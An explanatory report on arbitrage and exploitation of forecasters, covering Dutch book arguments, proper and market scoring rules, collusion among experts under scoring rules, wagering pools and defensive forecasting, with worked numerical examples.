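# Whether outsiders can profit by betting against a predictor, and how bets change the predictor's incentives

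## What a bet against a predictor is

A bet against a predictor is a wager in which one party, the predictor, states how probable an event is, and another, the bettor, takes a position against that number at the odds it implies. The predictor may be a person, a computer program or a market. There is often a third party, such as an employer who pays the predictor for accuracy or a stranger who has money on the same event elsewhere. A side bet is a bet on the event made outside the arrangement that pays the predictor.

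Much of this betting now happens on prediction markets, exchanges where people trade contracts on future events. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) puts trading on that year's US elections at $2.7 billion across the two exchanges, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections.

The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Its price can then double as a probability: a contract that sells for $0.75 implies a 75 percent chance. Write p for the price, s for the number of contracts the bettor buys, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The bettor's profit is

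s(y − p),

and a negative s means selling contracts instead of buying them. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, use the same expression for the winnings of a gambler who tests a forecaster by betting at the forecaster's own odds. If the event's real probability is q, the profit averages s(q − p). Someone who buys 100 contracts at $0.60 makes $40 or loses $60. If q is 0.70, the purchase is worth $10 on average. If q is 0.55, it costs $5 on average, however confident the buyer felt.

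### Three ways to profit

Arbitrage is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, so the bettor needs no opinion about the event. If a predictor prices rain at 0.55 and no rain at 0.40, an outsider can buy a $1 contract on each for a total of 95 cents and collect $1 either way. A set of bets that guarantees the predictor a loss like this is called a Dutch book. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, warned that an automated trader could become a "money pump" through errors in calculating its probabilities.

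The more familiar way to profit is to have better information. The predictor's prices may be consistent with each other, but the bettor's q is closer to the truth than p is. Any single bet can still lose, and disagreeing with the price is not enough to make a profit. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes an analysis which found that more than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the 2026 midterms.

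A bettor can also win over a long series by finding an error that the predictor keeps repeating. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives a strict definition of this long-run exploitation, which is unlimited winnings for a trader whose possible loss is limited. In its simplest example, a market prices the statement "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day forever, so a trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents a day.

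A bettor can also profit from a less crude error. Suppose a predictor prices a run of events at 0.50 and 60 percent of them happen. A bettor who spends a fifth of her current capital on each one multiplies that capital by 1.2 when she wins and by 0.8 when she loses. She never reaches zero, and with the expected share of wins she has about seven times her starting capital after 100 events and more than 20,000 times after 500, though no real counterparty would keep offering that price or be able to pay that much. Vovk and colleagues cite a classical inequality which says that if the forecasts are the true probabilities, a bettor who cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in C chance of ever multiplying her starting capital by C. A hundredfold gain is therefore strong evidence against the predictor, provided that the bettor was not one of thousands who tried.

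### Forecasts with no money behind them

Publishing a probability does not by itself put anyone's money at risk. In June 2020 an election model that the statistician Andrew Gelman worked on for *The Economist* gave Joe Biden an 84 percent chance of winning the US presidency, while the odds on a prediction market implied 53 percent. In *On the ethics of pollsters or journalists or political scientists betting on prediction markets*, Gelman (2023) recalls that he seriously considered buying Biden contracts but decided not to. He was unsure it was legal, the stakes on offer were small, and he saw a conflict of interest. A public loss would also have made him look foolish, and a win would not have persuaded people who did not already respect him.

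An outsider who put Biden's chance at 70 percent would have thought the model was 14 points too high and would gladly have sold contracts at 84 cents. But nobody was buying at that price. The market price was 53 cents, and at that price she would have wanted to buy. So even if the model was badly wrong, she had no way to profit from the error, because a bettor can exploit a forecast only when someone is willing to trade at the price it implies.

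Some people think forecasters should bet at their own odds. In 2012 the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model made Barack Obama a favourite at between 3 and 4 to 1, offered a critic a bet, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which published him, objected. Tabarrok (2012), in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*, defended Silver and also argued that a forecaster who believes his own odds should accept either side of a modest bet at those odds, and could let a coin toss decide which. This seems right for one modest bet with a coin toss. An offer open to anyone is riskier, because the bettors choose the side and some of them will know more than the forecaster.

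### Paying for accuracy

A predictor can also earn money without any bettor. A patron who wants a good forecast can pay according to how accurate it turns out to be, but some payment formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 0.70 chance, and her penalty is the absolute difference between her report and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She expects a penalty of 0.42 if she reports 0.70, but only 0.30 if she reports 1.

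A proper scoring rule is a payment under which reporting one's true belief maximises expected pay (or, for a penalty, minimises the expected penalty). It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. His rule squares the distance: the penalty is (p − y)². For a forecaster who believes q, the expected penalty works out as

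(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when she reports p = q. If her belief is 0.70, her average loss is 0.21 if she reports it honestly and 0.25 if she reports 0.90.

The logarithmic rule, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, pays b ln p if the event happens and b ln(1 − p) if it does not, where b sets the size of the stakes. The expected payment is again highest at p = q. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Brier's penalty never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with Brier's rule, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule.

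A predictor's profit and its score measure different things. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting programs, uses the Brier score partly for this reason. A program can raise its trading profit by taking big positions on near-certain events, whatever the quality of its predictions, but it cannot improve its expected Brier score by reporting probabilities that differ from its actual estimates.

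### Turning a score into a bet

Scoring rules work well for one forecaster but are awkward to use with many, because ten experts will give the patron who pays them ten different probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the market scoring rule to solve this problem. It keeps one current probability, which anyone may replace with a new one. Whoever does so receives the score of the new report minus the score of the old one, and must pay if the difference is negative. Hanson describes each user as in effect paying off the previous user, so the patron pays off only the last.

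Brier's rule shows most plainly why this amounts to a bet. A trader who moves the probability from p to p′ receives the old penalty minus the new one, (p − y)² − (p′ − y)², and a line of algebra turns that into

2(p′ − p) × (y − (p + p′)/2).

This is the profit formula s(y − p) again. The trader has bought 2(p′ − p) contracts at a price halfway between the old probability and the new one.

The logarithmic rule does the same with a slightly different average price. Sun, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, give the trader's gain as b ln(p′/p), where p and p′ are the old and new probabilities of whichever outcome occurs. Take b = 1, a current price of 0.60 and a trader who believes 0.70. If she moves the price to 0.70, she gains ln(0.70/0.60) = 0.154 when the event happens. When it does not, the relevant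 probabilities are those of the opposite outcome, which she has lowered from 0.40 to 0.30, and she loses 0.288. Her expected profit is 0.7 × 0.154 − 0.3 × 0.288, or about 0.022. Stopping short or overshooting leaves her worse off:

| New price | If the event happens | If it does not | Expected profit at a belief of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | +0.080 | −0.134 | +0.016 |
| 0.70 | +0.154 | −0.288 | +0.022 |
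| 0.80 | +0.288 | −0.693 | −0.007 |

The move to 0.70 is equivalent to buying 0.442 contracts for 0.288, an average of about 65 cents each, because the price rises as she buys. If she could have bought them all at the opening price of 60 cents, her expected profit would have been twice as large. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, treats the rise in price as compensation for adverse selection. Bets tend to come mostly from people who know more than the party offering them, so when people buy, the price was probably too low.

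### What the market maker can lose

A program that runs such a rule is a market maker, which always quotes a price and takes the other side of the trade. An ordinary exchange only matches traders with each other and carries no risk of its own. A market maker does carry risk, but its loss is limited because the payments to successive traders cancel, except for the terms set by the opening and closing prices. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, gives the total loss as b ln(closing price / opening price), using the prices of the outcome that occurs. If trading opens at 0.50 and closes at 0.70 and the event happens, the operator loses 0.336b, regardless of how many traders moved the price.

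No closing price can exceed 1, so the operator can lose at most b ln 2, about 0.693b, on two outcomes that start at even odds. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010), a survey, gives the limit for m equally likely outcomes as b ln m. The operator can therefore cap her loss in advance by choosing b. To lose no more than $1,000 on a two-outcome question, she sets b at $1,000/ln 2, roughly $1,443. The trade from 0.60 to 0.70 then has an expected profit of about $31 for a trader whose 0.70 is correct. Unequal starting prices raise the maximum loss. A market that opens at 0.10 can lose 2.30b if the event happens, although the expected cost is at most 0.325b if 0.10 was a fair opening price.

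The limit applies to each question separately, so it rules out long-run exploitation only on a single question. An operator who opens a new market every day, with prices that are wrong in the same way each time, can lose up to b ln 2 a day for as long as she funds them.

The operator accepts an expected loss because it wants the forecast. Chen and Pennock observe that someone who wants information may be happy to pay for it, and that without a subsidy there may be little to buy. Purely rational traders who can win only from each other should refuse to trade, since each would suspect that a willing partner knows something. The operator's expected loss gives them a reason to trade. The LessWrong essay *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* explains that a trader who learns a fact can expect to earn b times the information that fact carries about the event, so doubling b doubles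 the reward for finding things out. The operator bears the whole cost, but anyone who can see the price can use the forecast.

The guarantee of honesty covers only traders who care solely about their average winnings and ignore the later effects of what they reveal. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which an expert does better by hiding information, even though he has no side bet and no interest in the event itself. The expert receives one clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, while the public receives a clue on Monday. Any two different clues are enough to work out the exact answer. If the expert reports truthfully on Sunday, there is a 50 percent chance that the public solves the problem on Monday. If he hides his clue, he has a 75 percent chance of announcing the exact answer himself on Tuesday, which is worth more under the logarithmic rule.

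This report covers who can profit by betting against a predictor and how the bets change the predictor's incentives, especially when a side bet is worth more to it than its pay for accuracy. The evidence comes from theorems and thought experiments, from laboratory and field experiments, from the records of bookmakers, exchanges and AI forecasters, and from reported cases of people who knew the result early or tried to change it.

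## Guaranteed profit from forecasts that conflict

An outsider who knows nothing about an event can still make a sure profit on it if two prices conflict. Both prices may come from the same predictor, a case philosophers have argued about for a century. Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in a 1926 essay on degrees of belief. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti called probabilities "coherent" if they don't allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the predictor a loss.

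### Inconsistent prices from one predictor

Suppose that A and B cannot both happen, like two candidates winning the same seat. A predictor will trade $1 contracts in either direction at 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.80 for "A or B". The last price ought to be 0.70. An outsider buys A and B for 0.70 together, sells "A or B" for 0.80, and has 0.10 in hand before anything happens. Her later payments then cancel:

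| Outcome | She collects on A and B | She pays on "A or B" | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| B happens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Neither happens | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

If the price of "A or B" were too low, at 0.60, she would reverse all three trades and again keep 0.10.

The Dutch book theorem shows that a bettor can guarantee a profit against a predictor who buys and sells bets at prices that violate any basic law of probability. For bets that pay $1, these laws require that no price be negative, that a bet on a certainty cost exactly $1, and that a bet on either of two mutually exclusive events cost the sum of their separate prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to exploit a violation of each law.

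Conditional forecasts must also be consistent with the predictor's other forecasts. Hájek's survey *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the conditional bet, which refunds its price if the condition fails. Suppose a predictor gives B a 0.50 chance, "A and B" a 0.20 chance, and A a 0.50 chance if B happens. The last number should be 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. An outsider sells the conditional bet for $0.50, buys "A and B" for $0.20, and spends $0.25 on half a contract that B will not happen. She keeps the remaining $0.05 whatever happens. If A and B both happen, she collects $1 and pays $1. If B happens without A, nobody owes anything. If B doesn't happen, her half contract pays the $0.50 she has to refund.

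The threat of a guaranteed loss would not be a reason to obey the laws of probability if people who obeyed them were just as exposed to it. Hájek compares such an argument to warning people that they will die if they break a rule, when those who keep it die as well. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if the prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The proof is short, and *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that it only requires looking at expectations. When every price equals a probability from one consistent set, each bet has an average profit of zero under those probabilities. Any finite collection of the bets therefore also averages zero, so it cannot make money in every outcome.

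An outsider who has already seen the result can take money from a consistent predictor without risk, but that profit comes from better information, not arbitrage. The distinction is harder to draw in mathematics. A predictor who has no idea whether a complicated statement is provable might sensibly price it at 0.50, and anyone who has the proof can then buy at a sure profit. Under the theorem, that predictor is inconsistent, although her price may fairly reflect her evidence.

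### Can the predictor avoid the loss?

The predictor can refuse to bet, and inconsistent prices lose her no money until someone trades on them. The prices above would even earn her 0.10 if she were on the other side of all three trades. Hájek calls this kind of guaranteed profit a "Czech book", and it seems to make inconsistency as much an opportunity as a danger. He responds by letting people accept bets that favour them as well as bets that are exactly fair. A consistent person can then also take a sure gain when offered one, so the inconsistent person has no advantage.

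Ramsey, and later Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt, gave a different reply to the objection that the predictor can refuse to bet. They treated the sure loss as a dramatic illustration of a fault that exists whether or not anyone bets. Contracts on A and on B together pay exactly what a contract on "A or B" pays, yet the predictor values the pair at 0.70 and the single contract at 0.80. This reply is good enough for a reader of the forecast, because at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. But an outsider who wants to make money needs a predictor who has to trade, such as a market maker.

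Another objection is that a package of bets can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Hájek imagines someone who needs bus fare home and is offered two bets, neither of which pays enough for a ticket. Each bet alone is worth little to him, but the two together could get him home. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz applies the point to mutually exclusive events, where the Dutch book needs at least three trades. A predictor who cares about the net result of all her trades has no obvious reason to make them all.

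Hájek does not think the problem has an easy solution, since an argument restricted to cases without such interference would not cover some inconsistent people. The bus-fare problem mostly disappears when the stakes are small sums of money. Schwarz's point still holds, because a predictor who keeps track of her whole position can foresee the loss and turn down the last trade. A program that prices each contract separately will make that trade and take the loss.

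### Consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong

If a predictor prices heads at 0.90 and tails at 0.10 for a fair coin, her prices are consistent, so nobody can build a Dutch book against her. But anyone who pays her 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 on tails makes 40 cents a toss on average. *An almost-Dutch Book argument for the Principal Principle* (2018) likewise notes that someone can break the rule that beliefs should match known chances and still face no sure loss.

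Another predictor prices heads at 0.50 and tails at 0.49. Because these prices are inconsistent, an outsider who buys both contracts takes a cent from her every time. She is still a much better forecaster than the other predictor. Hájek similarly prefers a certain loss of a penny to a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Consistency checks are useful because they can be done before the outcome is known, but passing one is weak evidence of accuracy.

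### Two consistent predictors who disagree

Suppose two predictors, each of whose own forecasts are consistent, price a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. One prices it at $0.60 and the other at $0.80. An outsider buys a contract from the first and sells one to the second, which gives her $0.20 upfront. If the event happens, she collects $1 from the first predictor and pays $1 to the second. If it doesn't, neither contract pays. She keeps the $0.20 in both cases.

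Each predictor made a trade that was fair by its own forecast, and one of them will come out ahead. If the event happens, the predictor at 0.60 loses 0.40 and the predictor at 0.80 gains 0.20. If it does not happen, the first gains 0.60 and the second loses 0.80. Either way, they lose 0.20 between them, which is the outsider's profit. That profit would be the same even if the true chance were 0.10, so it doesn't show which predictor was right.

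The two predictors could have kept the money themselves by trading with each other. If they trade a contract at 0.70, each expects to gain 0.10 by his own estimate, and nothing is left for an outsider. *When cooperation is beneficial to all agents* (2026), a paper in mathematical finance, covers a general version of this. It uses the term "collective arbitrage" for a riskless gain that a group can reach by cooperating. The interesting case is when no member's own market offers any arbitrage.

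Philosophers disagree about whether a joint loss like this shows a defect in anyone's thinking, though the outsider makes 0.20 either way. David Christensen compared one person whose opinions change over time to a husband and wife who disagree. A bookmaker could take money from the couple, but he argued that this does not make either of them irrational. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, replies that Dutch books and disagreements between people both require the same kind of uncorrected fault, so there is no principled reason to blame someone only for the Dutch book. Christensen seems right about the couple, who may have seen different evidence.

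### The same gap inside scoring rules

A patron who pays experts with a proper scoring rule might seem safe from all this, since each expert does best by reporting honestly. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, showed that the guarantee fails when experts can cooperate. Take two experts who believe 0.60 and 0.80, and score each with the Brier penalty. They can cut their joint penalty by both reporting 0.70:

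| | Joint penalty if the event happens | Joint penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports of 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 |
| Both report 0.70 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| Saving | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The saving is the same in both columns because it depends only on how far the experts' reports are from their average, not on the outcome. The experts' total penalty is the penalty for their average report, counted once for each expert, plus the sum of their squared distances from that average. If they all report the average, the second part disappears. For experts at 0.40 and 0.60, this saves 0.10² + 0.10², or 0.02. Experts at 0.20 and 0.80 save nine times as much, because their distances from the average are three times as large and are squared.

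Without a side payment, only one of the two experts gains. If the event happens, the expert who believed 0.60 saves 0.07 and the other loses 0.05. If it doesn't, the first loses 0.13 and the other saves 0.15. Suppose the more confident expert also buys a fifth of a contract from her colleague at a price of 0.70. She then receives 0.06 from him if the event happens and pays him 0.14 if it doesn't, which leaves each of them 0.01 better off in both cases. The agreement to share the saving is therefore a side bet, the same trade that the two predictors in the last example could have made with each other.

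Chun and Shachter proved that every strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events has this weakness whenever the experts disagree. The best joint report is not always the plain average. Under the logarithmic rule, experts with forecasts of 0.60 and 0.80 together gain the same amount whichever outcome occurs if they both report about 0.71. With b = 1, that gain is 0.049.

The experts can cooperate without knowing it. A web portal could collect their forecasts, pay each person what an honest report would have earned, and submit the average forecast to the patron in each person's name. The portal would make a sure profit whenever its users disagreed, even if it knew nothing about the event.

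When the experts agree to give the same report, the patron pays them more, sees a consensus that does not exist, and can no longer tell which expert deserves more trust next time. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of three experts who put the chance of rain at 40, 50 and 90 percent. Their average is 60 percent, but any shared report between about 54.6 and 63.7 percent guarantees them a gain, so the patron also cannot reliably infer the average from it. Chun and Shachter point out one harmless case, in which the patron wants only the experts' weighted average and uses the quadratic rule, and the experts agree to report that average.

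Hanson's market scoring rule is harder to exploit because each trader is paid the score of their own report minus the score of the report just before it. Chun and Shachter could prove arbitrage under this rule only by assuming that an outsider reports before every member of the coalition and ignores what the members have done. They admit these conditions are rather strong.

### Paying experts jointly

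Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment could prevent this kind of collusion, but Neyman and Roughgarden found one that does. With two experts, a simple solution is to pay each her own score minus the other's. Each still does best by reporting honestly, since she doesn't control the amount subtracted. Their payments always add up to zero, so colluding can't raise their total.

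With three or more experts, a fixed total stops everyone from colluding at once, but two of them can still gain at the expense of the third. Neyman and Roughgarden's general rule pays expert i, out of m experts,

(score of i's report) − (m − 1)² × (score of the others' average report) + α × (probability the others' average gave to what happened),

where α is a constant that has to be either negative or very large. The multiplier (m − 1)² has been chosen so that a coalition's total pay depends only on the sum of its members' reports. If the experts at 0.60 and 0.80 both move to 0.70, the sum stays at 1.40 and they gain nothing. The last term deals with coalitions that change the sum. With a negative α, a coalition that raises its average report loses money if the event happens, and one that lowers it loses money if the event does not happen. No change helps in both cases.

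That is an odd incentive, because the coalition earns less when it gives more probability to what occurs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, gives an example with three experts who are all certain that an event will happen, and α just below zero. If they report honestly, each expects slightly less than 0, which is the perfect individual score. If all three report that the event is impossible, each expects 6. This does not count as arbitrage, because the lie would cost them money if the event didn't happen, but all three are certain that it will.

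Neyman and Roughgarden call this weaker opportunity expected arbitrage, in which a coalition can misreport so that its members expect its total pay to rise. The thesis adds that the members can always divide the gain so that each expects to profit. Each takes what he would have been paid under honest reports, plus an equal share of the difference between the coalition's total pay and what honest reports would have paid it. Whether a strictly proper rule could prevent expected arbitrage was left open.

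Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, proposes using randomness to address arbitrage. The patron collects all the reports, divides the experts into random pairs, and pays each expert the difference between her score and her partner's. A variant arranges the experts in a random ring and pays each her score minus that of the neighbour behind her. Payments add up to zero in both schemes, so the whole group cannot raise its total.

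Smaller coalitions can still profit by colluding, and Edwards's proofs don't cover them. For example, the experts at 0.60 and 0.80 could be in a group of four and both report 0.70. One time in three, the draw pairs them with each other, and their joint payoff is zero whatever they report. Otherwise it pairs them with the two outsiders, and they gain a combined 0.02 in Brier terms whether or not the event happens. They can't lose by colluding, and they gain about 0.013 on average. The ring gives them the same average gain, but some draws can leave them worse off. The random schemes therefore do not settle Neyman and Roughgarden's question.

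### Arbitrage in betting pools

In a wagering pool, the bettors put up the money themselves. Each states a probability and a wager, and the pool pays those who score above average and charges the rest. In 2008, Nicolas Lambert and colleagues designed a family of such pools in which each bettor does best by reporting honestly and nobody can lose more than the wager. Chen, Devanur and colleagues (2014), in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, found that a bettor acting alone can guarantee a profit in these pools.

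Suppose three people each wager $1, and two of them report probabilities of 0.60 and 0.80. If the third reports 0.70, her Brier penalty is 0.01 below the average of the other two whether or not the event happens. Under the pool's formula, this gives her a sure profit of two-thirds of a cent. She can't lose money with any report from about 0.684 to 0.707, but she has to guess where that range lies because everyone reports at the same time. The sure profit also gives her no reason to lie, since if she has her own opinion, she expects to earn more by reporting it.

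Chen and colleagues remove the opportunity by scoring each bettor against the others' average report instead of the average of their scores. A bettor who copies that average report then earns exactly nothing. In the example, the organiser keeps one cent of the three dollars whatever happens, so the profit from disagreement now goes to the organiser instead of a bettor.

As a side effect of the change, a rival's better forecast can help a bettor in the new pools, whereas in the old ones it could only hurt her. Chen and colleagues describe three people who report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 with equal wagers. The bettor at 0.4 earns nothing, because the other two reports also average 0.4. If the person at 0.1 switches to 0.4, which the middle bettor considers the right answer, the other two reports average 0.55 and the middle bettor expects a profit.

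The new pools also stop only bettors who act alone. If the bettors at 0.60 and 0.80 agree to report 0.70, they recover the organiser's cent. Neyman and Roughgarden's rule also compares each expert with the average of the others, but its larger multiplier blocks this agreement. However, the rule does not limit each expert's loss to a fixed wager.

The design relies on people who bet once, care only about average winnings, and keep their opinions when they learn that others disagree. Chen and colleagues have in mind companies whose programs bet within milliseconds on whether a web user will respond to an advertisement, which leaves no time to reconsider. If people revised their forecasts after seeing each other's, they would disagree less, and there would be less profit to collect.

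### Fees, limits and refusals

These theorems show what is possible under stated rules. In the Dutch book case, the rules are that the predictor takes either side of a bet at the same price, charges no fees and always pays. Researchers have found conflicting prices on real exchanges and inconsistent probabilities in language models' forecasts, but what an outsider could earn from them depends on how far those rules hold in practice.

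Small trading costs can turn a guaranteed profit into a loss. If the predictor in the opening example sells 5 cents above her stated price and buys 5 cents below it, the outsider pays 0.80 for A and B and receives 0.75 for "A or B", which turns a sure gain of 0.10 into a sure loss of 0.05. The same spread only halves the profit from trading between the predictors at 0.60 and 0.80. If both predictors instead charge a tenth of any winnings, the outsider keeps 0.16 if the event happens and 0.12 if it doesn't.

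If the predictor accepts at most $60 from each customer, a customer can buy only 100 contracts at 0.60, so she makes at most $20 by selling 100 at 0.80. She also has to tie up money until the event is settled. Buying at 0.60 and setting aside enough to cover the sale at 0.80 ties up 80 cents per contract for a profit of 20 cents, which is a good return over a month but less than 6 percent a year over four years. If the gap between the two prices is only 3 cents, she ties up 97 cents to make 3, and a savings account might pay more over a year.

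The outsider also needs to complete both trades. If the predictor at 0.80 refuses after she has bought at 0.60, she is left with an ordinary bet on an event she may know nothing about. And both contracts must cover the same event. Suppose she buys "the candidate takes office" at 0.60 and sells "the candidate wins the election" at 0.80. If the candidate wins but dies before the inauguration, she loses 80 cents across the two contracts.

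## Forecasts chosen so that no bettor wins in the long run

A predictor whose prices are consistent every day can still lose money for years by repeating the same mistake. Statisticians and computer scientists have found ways to choose forecasts that prevent this, even if the predictor knows nothing about the events and an adversary picks the outcomes.

### Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality

Vovk and colleagues describe betting against forecasts as a game with three players. Forecaster is the predictor, Skeptic is the bettor, and Reality stands for whatever decides the outcomes. Skeptic starts with a capital of 1, and each round has four steps:

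1. Reality reveals any background information, such as today's weather map.
2. Forecaster names a price p.
3. Skeptic buys or sells s contracts at that price.
4. Reality reveals the outcome y (1 or 0).

Skeptic's capital then changes by the bettor's usual profit, s(y − p). He must keep his trades small enough that his capital can never fall below zero. If he becomes rich anyway, the forecasts were bad. Reality can choose any outcome and may look at the price first.

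The central result of defensive forecasting changes one rule. Skeptic must now announce, before Forecaster names a price, how many contracts he would trade at every possible price. Call this plan S(p). It has to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the price changes his order only slightly. Forecaster can then make sure that his capital never rises in any round, whatever the outcome. There are three cases:

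- If S(p) is zero at some price, she names that price and Skeptic doesn't trade.
- If S(p) is positive at every price, she names 1. Skeptic pays $1 for contracts that return at most $1.
- If S(p) is negative at every price, she names 0. Skeptic gives away contracts for nothing and may have to pay out on them.

A continuous plan cannot switch from buying to selling without passing through zero, so one of these cases always applies, which completes the proof.

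Suppose Skeptic thinks an event has a 0.70 chance and plans to trade 0.70 − p contracts, where p is the probability Forecaster names and the price in dollars of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. He would buy 0.1 contracts at 0.60 and sell 0.2 at 0.90. Forecaster names 0.70, so he doesn't trade. If she had named 0.60 and his estimate was right, he would have made one cent on average.

The forecaster has copied 0.70 without checking whether it is a good estimate. Copying it protects her only from the bettor whose plan she knew. If the real chance is 0.20, someone else could sell her contracts at 0.70 for an average profit of 50 cents each.

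The calculation is easy even for a complicated plan. The method in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) first tests the prices 1 and 0. If neither works, it repeatedly halves the interval that contains the zero, and ten halvings locate the zero to within a thousandth. The paper describes the method as bookkeeping because it corrects past errors and assumes nothing about the future.

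### Combining many bettors into one

Forecaster can defend herself against many bettors by adding their plans together and treating the group as a single Skeptic, because the sum of continuous plans is also continuous. At the price where their combined order is zero, the bettors may still trade, but only with each other.

Suppose two bettors each have a capital of 1, and one believes the probability of each event is 0.70 while the other believes it is 0.40. At price p, each trades a number of contracts equal to their capital times (belief − p). Their orders balance at 0.55, where the first buys 0.15 contracts and the second sells 0.15. If the event happens, the first gains 0.0675 and the second loses the same amount. The first bettor now has more capital, so in the next round their orders balance at 0.56. If 70 percent of the events happen over time, he will gradually take the other's money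 and the price will approach 0.70. Forecaster learns from the bets without taking a position herself.

This also limits what any one bettor can win. The group's total capital never rises and nobody's capital falls below zero, so no member can hold more than the whole group started with. If 200 bettors start with equal shares, none can multiply his money more than 200-fold. The list of bettors can be infinite if their starting shares add up to 1, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do.

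### How calibration follows

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her prices imply, so that 30 percent of the events she prices at 0.30 happen. She can achieve this by including in her calculations imaginary bettors who would profit if her prices were not calibrated.

For prices near 0.30, the predictor invents one bettor who buys and another who sells. Each trades only when the price is close to 0.30, at 0.05 contracts for every dollar he has. His orders shrink gradually towards the edges of that range, which keeps his plan continuous in the price. If 40 percent of the events she priced at 0.30 were happening, the buyer would multiply his money 200-fold in about 1,130 such forecasts. No bettor in a group of 200 can ever make more than that, so an error of that size can't last.

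More generally, suppose the buyer trades ε contracts per dollar (with ε at most 0.5) and can multiply his capital at most C times. His capital is a product of terms 1 + ε(y − p), one for each forecast in the range. Taking logarithms shows that after n of these forecasts

average of (y − p) ≤ ε + (ln C)/(εn),

apart from a small correction for the blurred edges. With ε = 0.05, C = 200 and n = 10,000, events can have happened at most about 6 percentage points more often than their prices implied. The selling bettor gives the same limit in the other direction. A smaller ε gives a tighter limit but needs more forecasts.

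Vovk and colleagues reduced all this to a short algorithm. For each possible price, it adds up the past errors y − p, giving most weight to those made at similar prices, and it picks a price at which the sum is zero. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of a standard rule based on the share of ones so far. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when 1,000 zeros followed. They rose again during a final run of 1,000 ones, but stayed around 0.50 for a while.

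The guarantee is weak for prices that Forecaster seldom uses. In *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, Vovk proved explicit limits on the errors of a closely related algorithm. After N forecasts, these limits guarantee good calibration near a given price only if far more than √N of the forecasts were close to it. He also showed that a hostile Reality can force errors as large as his general limit allows, so no other algorithm could improve on that limit.

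### When the bettor's side controls the outcome

The proof fails if Skeptic's plan can jump. Suppose he buys one contract whenever the price is below 0.50 and sells one whenever it is 0.50 or higher. No price makes his order zero. Suppose also that Reality is on his side and always makes the outcome go against the forecast:

| Price | Skeptic | Outcome | Skeptic's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | buys | happens | 0.80 |
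| 0.49 | buys | happens | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | sells | does not happen | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | sells | does not happen | 0.90 |

Events priced below 0.50 always happen and the others never do, so Skeptic wins at least 0.50 in every round. Forecaster can do no better than to name 0.50 each time. The statistician Philip Dawid described this sequence of outcomes in a 1985 comment on a paper by David Oakes. Their examples showed that no fixed rule for computing forecasts is calibrated on every sequence.

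Control over the outcome is not enough for Skeptic to win. If his plan slid smoothly from buying one contract at 0.49 to selling one at 0.50, Forecaster would name 0.495 and Skeptic would not trade. Vovk and colleagues use the same idea to answer Dawid. Against his sequence, their method produces prices that get ever closer to 0.50, some above it and some below, while about half of the events happen. A person who measures the prices with limited precision can't find the fault. This seems a fair defence of the forecasts, but it doesn't protect a predictor who trades on an exchange with prices in whole cents, where a bettor can buy at 49 and sell at 50.

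Randomness gives her better protection. Forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.50, and Reality has to fix the outcome before the toss. Skeptic buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one:

| Outcome | Profit if the price is 0.49 | Profit if the price is 0.50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | +0.51 | −0.50 | +0.005 |
| Does not happen | −0.49 | +0.50 | +0.005 |

Her expected loss drops from 0.50 to 0.005 a round, which is half the gap between the two prices. If she also halves the gap every round, her expected losses total at most a cent. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, proved a general version of this, in which the possible prices can be as close together as Forecaster likes. Tossing the coin in effect makes Skeptic's plan continuous.

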